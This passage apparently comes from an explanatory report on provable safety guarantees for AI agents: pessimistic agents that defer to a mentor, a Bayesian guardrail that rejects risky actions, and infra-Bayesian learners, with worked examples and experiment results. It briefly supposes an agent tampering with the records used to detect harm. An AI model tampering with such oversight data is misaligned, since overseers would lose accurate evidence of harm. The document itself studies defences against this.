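Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of asking for help falls towards zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity can recognise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

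1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world model. The number c is the relative weight of a variant that agrees with the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on this variant, which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, so evidence gathered before then cannot reduce its weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the variant in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds something better or asks the mentor. A pessimistic agent therefore treats an untested hypothesis as a reason for caution, while in the argument about imitators the same kind of hypothesis gives an agent an opportunity.

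The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. The theorem also treats harmless new events the same as harmful ones, so it discourages the agent from trying a new cure as much as from releasing a new disease. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer limits the probability that the agent will repeat it.

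### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks an agent's actions one at a time. The guardrail keeps many theories of the world, including theories about what causes harm, and rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. It works with any agent, however it is built, and could serve as the verifier in a Guaranteed Safe AI system.

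A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose an agent wants to pay an invoice that lists new bank details.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Plausible at α = 0.05 | Plausible at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the supplier has changed banks | 0.90 | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| a clerk mistyped the details | 0.08 | 10% | yes | yes |
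| a fraudster sent the invoice | 0.02 | 100% | no | yes |

The weighted average probability of harm is about 2.9%. The guardrail's estimate is 10% when α is 0.05 and 100% when α is 0.01. By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. For 95% confidence with α at 0.01, the true theory needs a prior weight above 20%. With a million equally likely theories, the same confidence requires α below 0.00000005.

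A stronger-looking result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the guardrail can rely on the single theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and its assumption usually fails because an agent's actions change what it observes next.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game played on a machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features add to a lever's average reward. The player has 25 turns, but an unusually high reward makes the machine explode. The guardrail considers all 1,024 possible patterns, so the true one is always among them.

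With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

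The guardrail also needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave collecting it to future work. They point out that a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records it make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampered with the records, the data would favour the wrong theory. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories and can refuse the first act of tampering, provided the theory of real harm counts tampering as harmful.

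### When no hypothesis is true

Both theorems assume that the true world is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight. Cohen and Hutter can make this almost certain by including every computable world model, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. Any set small enough to use will probably omit the true model of a market or a crowd.

A hypothesis close to the truth may not be enough for a safety bound. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the weight moves to the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. But closeness on average, like a KL limit on a policy, still allows large errors about rare events.

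For example, a bank might have 1,000 depositors who each withdraw on about 1% of days, including one day in a thousand when they all withdraw at once. If all the hypotheses assume that depositors decide independently, the data will favour the one with the correct 1% rate. That hypothesis gives a full bank run a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, per day instead of one in a thousand. A guardrail that uses only such hypotheses will miss the danger, however cautiously it is set.

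Here, a set of hypotheses replaces the single world model, and validation can only partly test that set. Observations that are very unlikely under every hypothesis are evidence that the set does not contain the true one. In the bank example, this evidence is not available until the first bank run.

### Hypotheses that predict only part of the world

Imprecise probability weakens the condition by not requiring a hypothesis to specify every probability exactly. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which an action succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time, and it is correct if the set contains the true distribution. This is like using a model that allows more events than can actually happen, but applied to probabilities.

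Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began presenting in 2020, is a theory of learning based on sets of hypotheses. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still counts the reward it would have received in them, so that a plan that was best at the start does not look worse later just because of how the agent updates.

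Research on how well such agents can learn is recent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) presents an algorithm for repeated choices under partial hypotheses and proves upper and lower bounds on its regret, which is how far its reward falls short of a benchmark. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped fund, extends the approach to more general decisions. One kind of hypothesis in that paper consists of a recommended action for each situation and a minimum for that action's reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. It doesn't constrain any other action, so it can be correct even if the rest of the world is too complicated to describe.

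In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. In a "risky" world, that lever occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one.

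| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The new agent was as safe as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and much safer than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, this caution lowered its score. Each use of the worse lever loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose it about 99 times.

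Aryal and colleagues present this as a step towards agents that remain robust when their models are wrong. The test shows that the agent can cope with a wrong prior, but it does not show how the agent would handle a trap missing from all its hypotheses, because the trap in the test was among them from the start. The program handles only small problems in which actions do not change the state of the world.

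A second test covers environments that respond to the agent's policy, where the likelihood-ratio bound fails. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The infra-Bayesian agent correctly leaves the dollar whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. An agent that deals with customers would have to learn how accurately they can predict its actions.

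Partial hypotheses are easier to validate than complete ones because each makes fewer claims. They must still contain the truth, and if they allow too much, every action has the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing. Past frequencies cannot establish an interval when other people may respond strategically. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for a test in which the payout rates can change at every step, and where the experimenters set the intervals themselves. An exchange can likewise set an interval for prices by rejecting trades outside a band, but a company cannot guarantee that some minimum share of customers will still trust it after reading its agent's emails.
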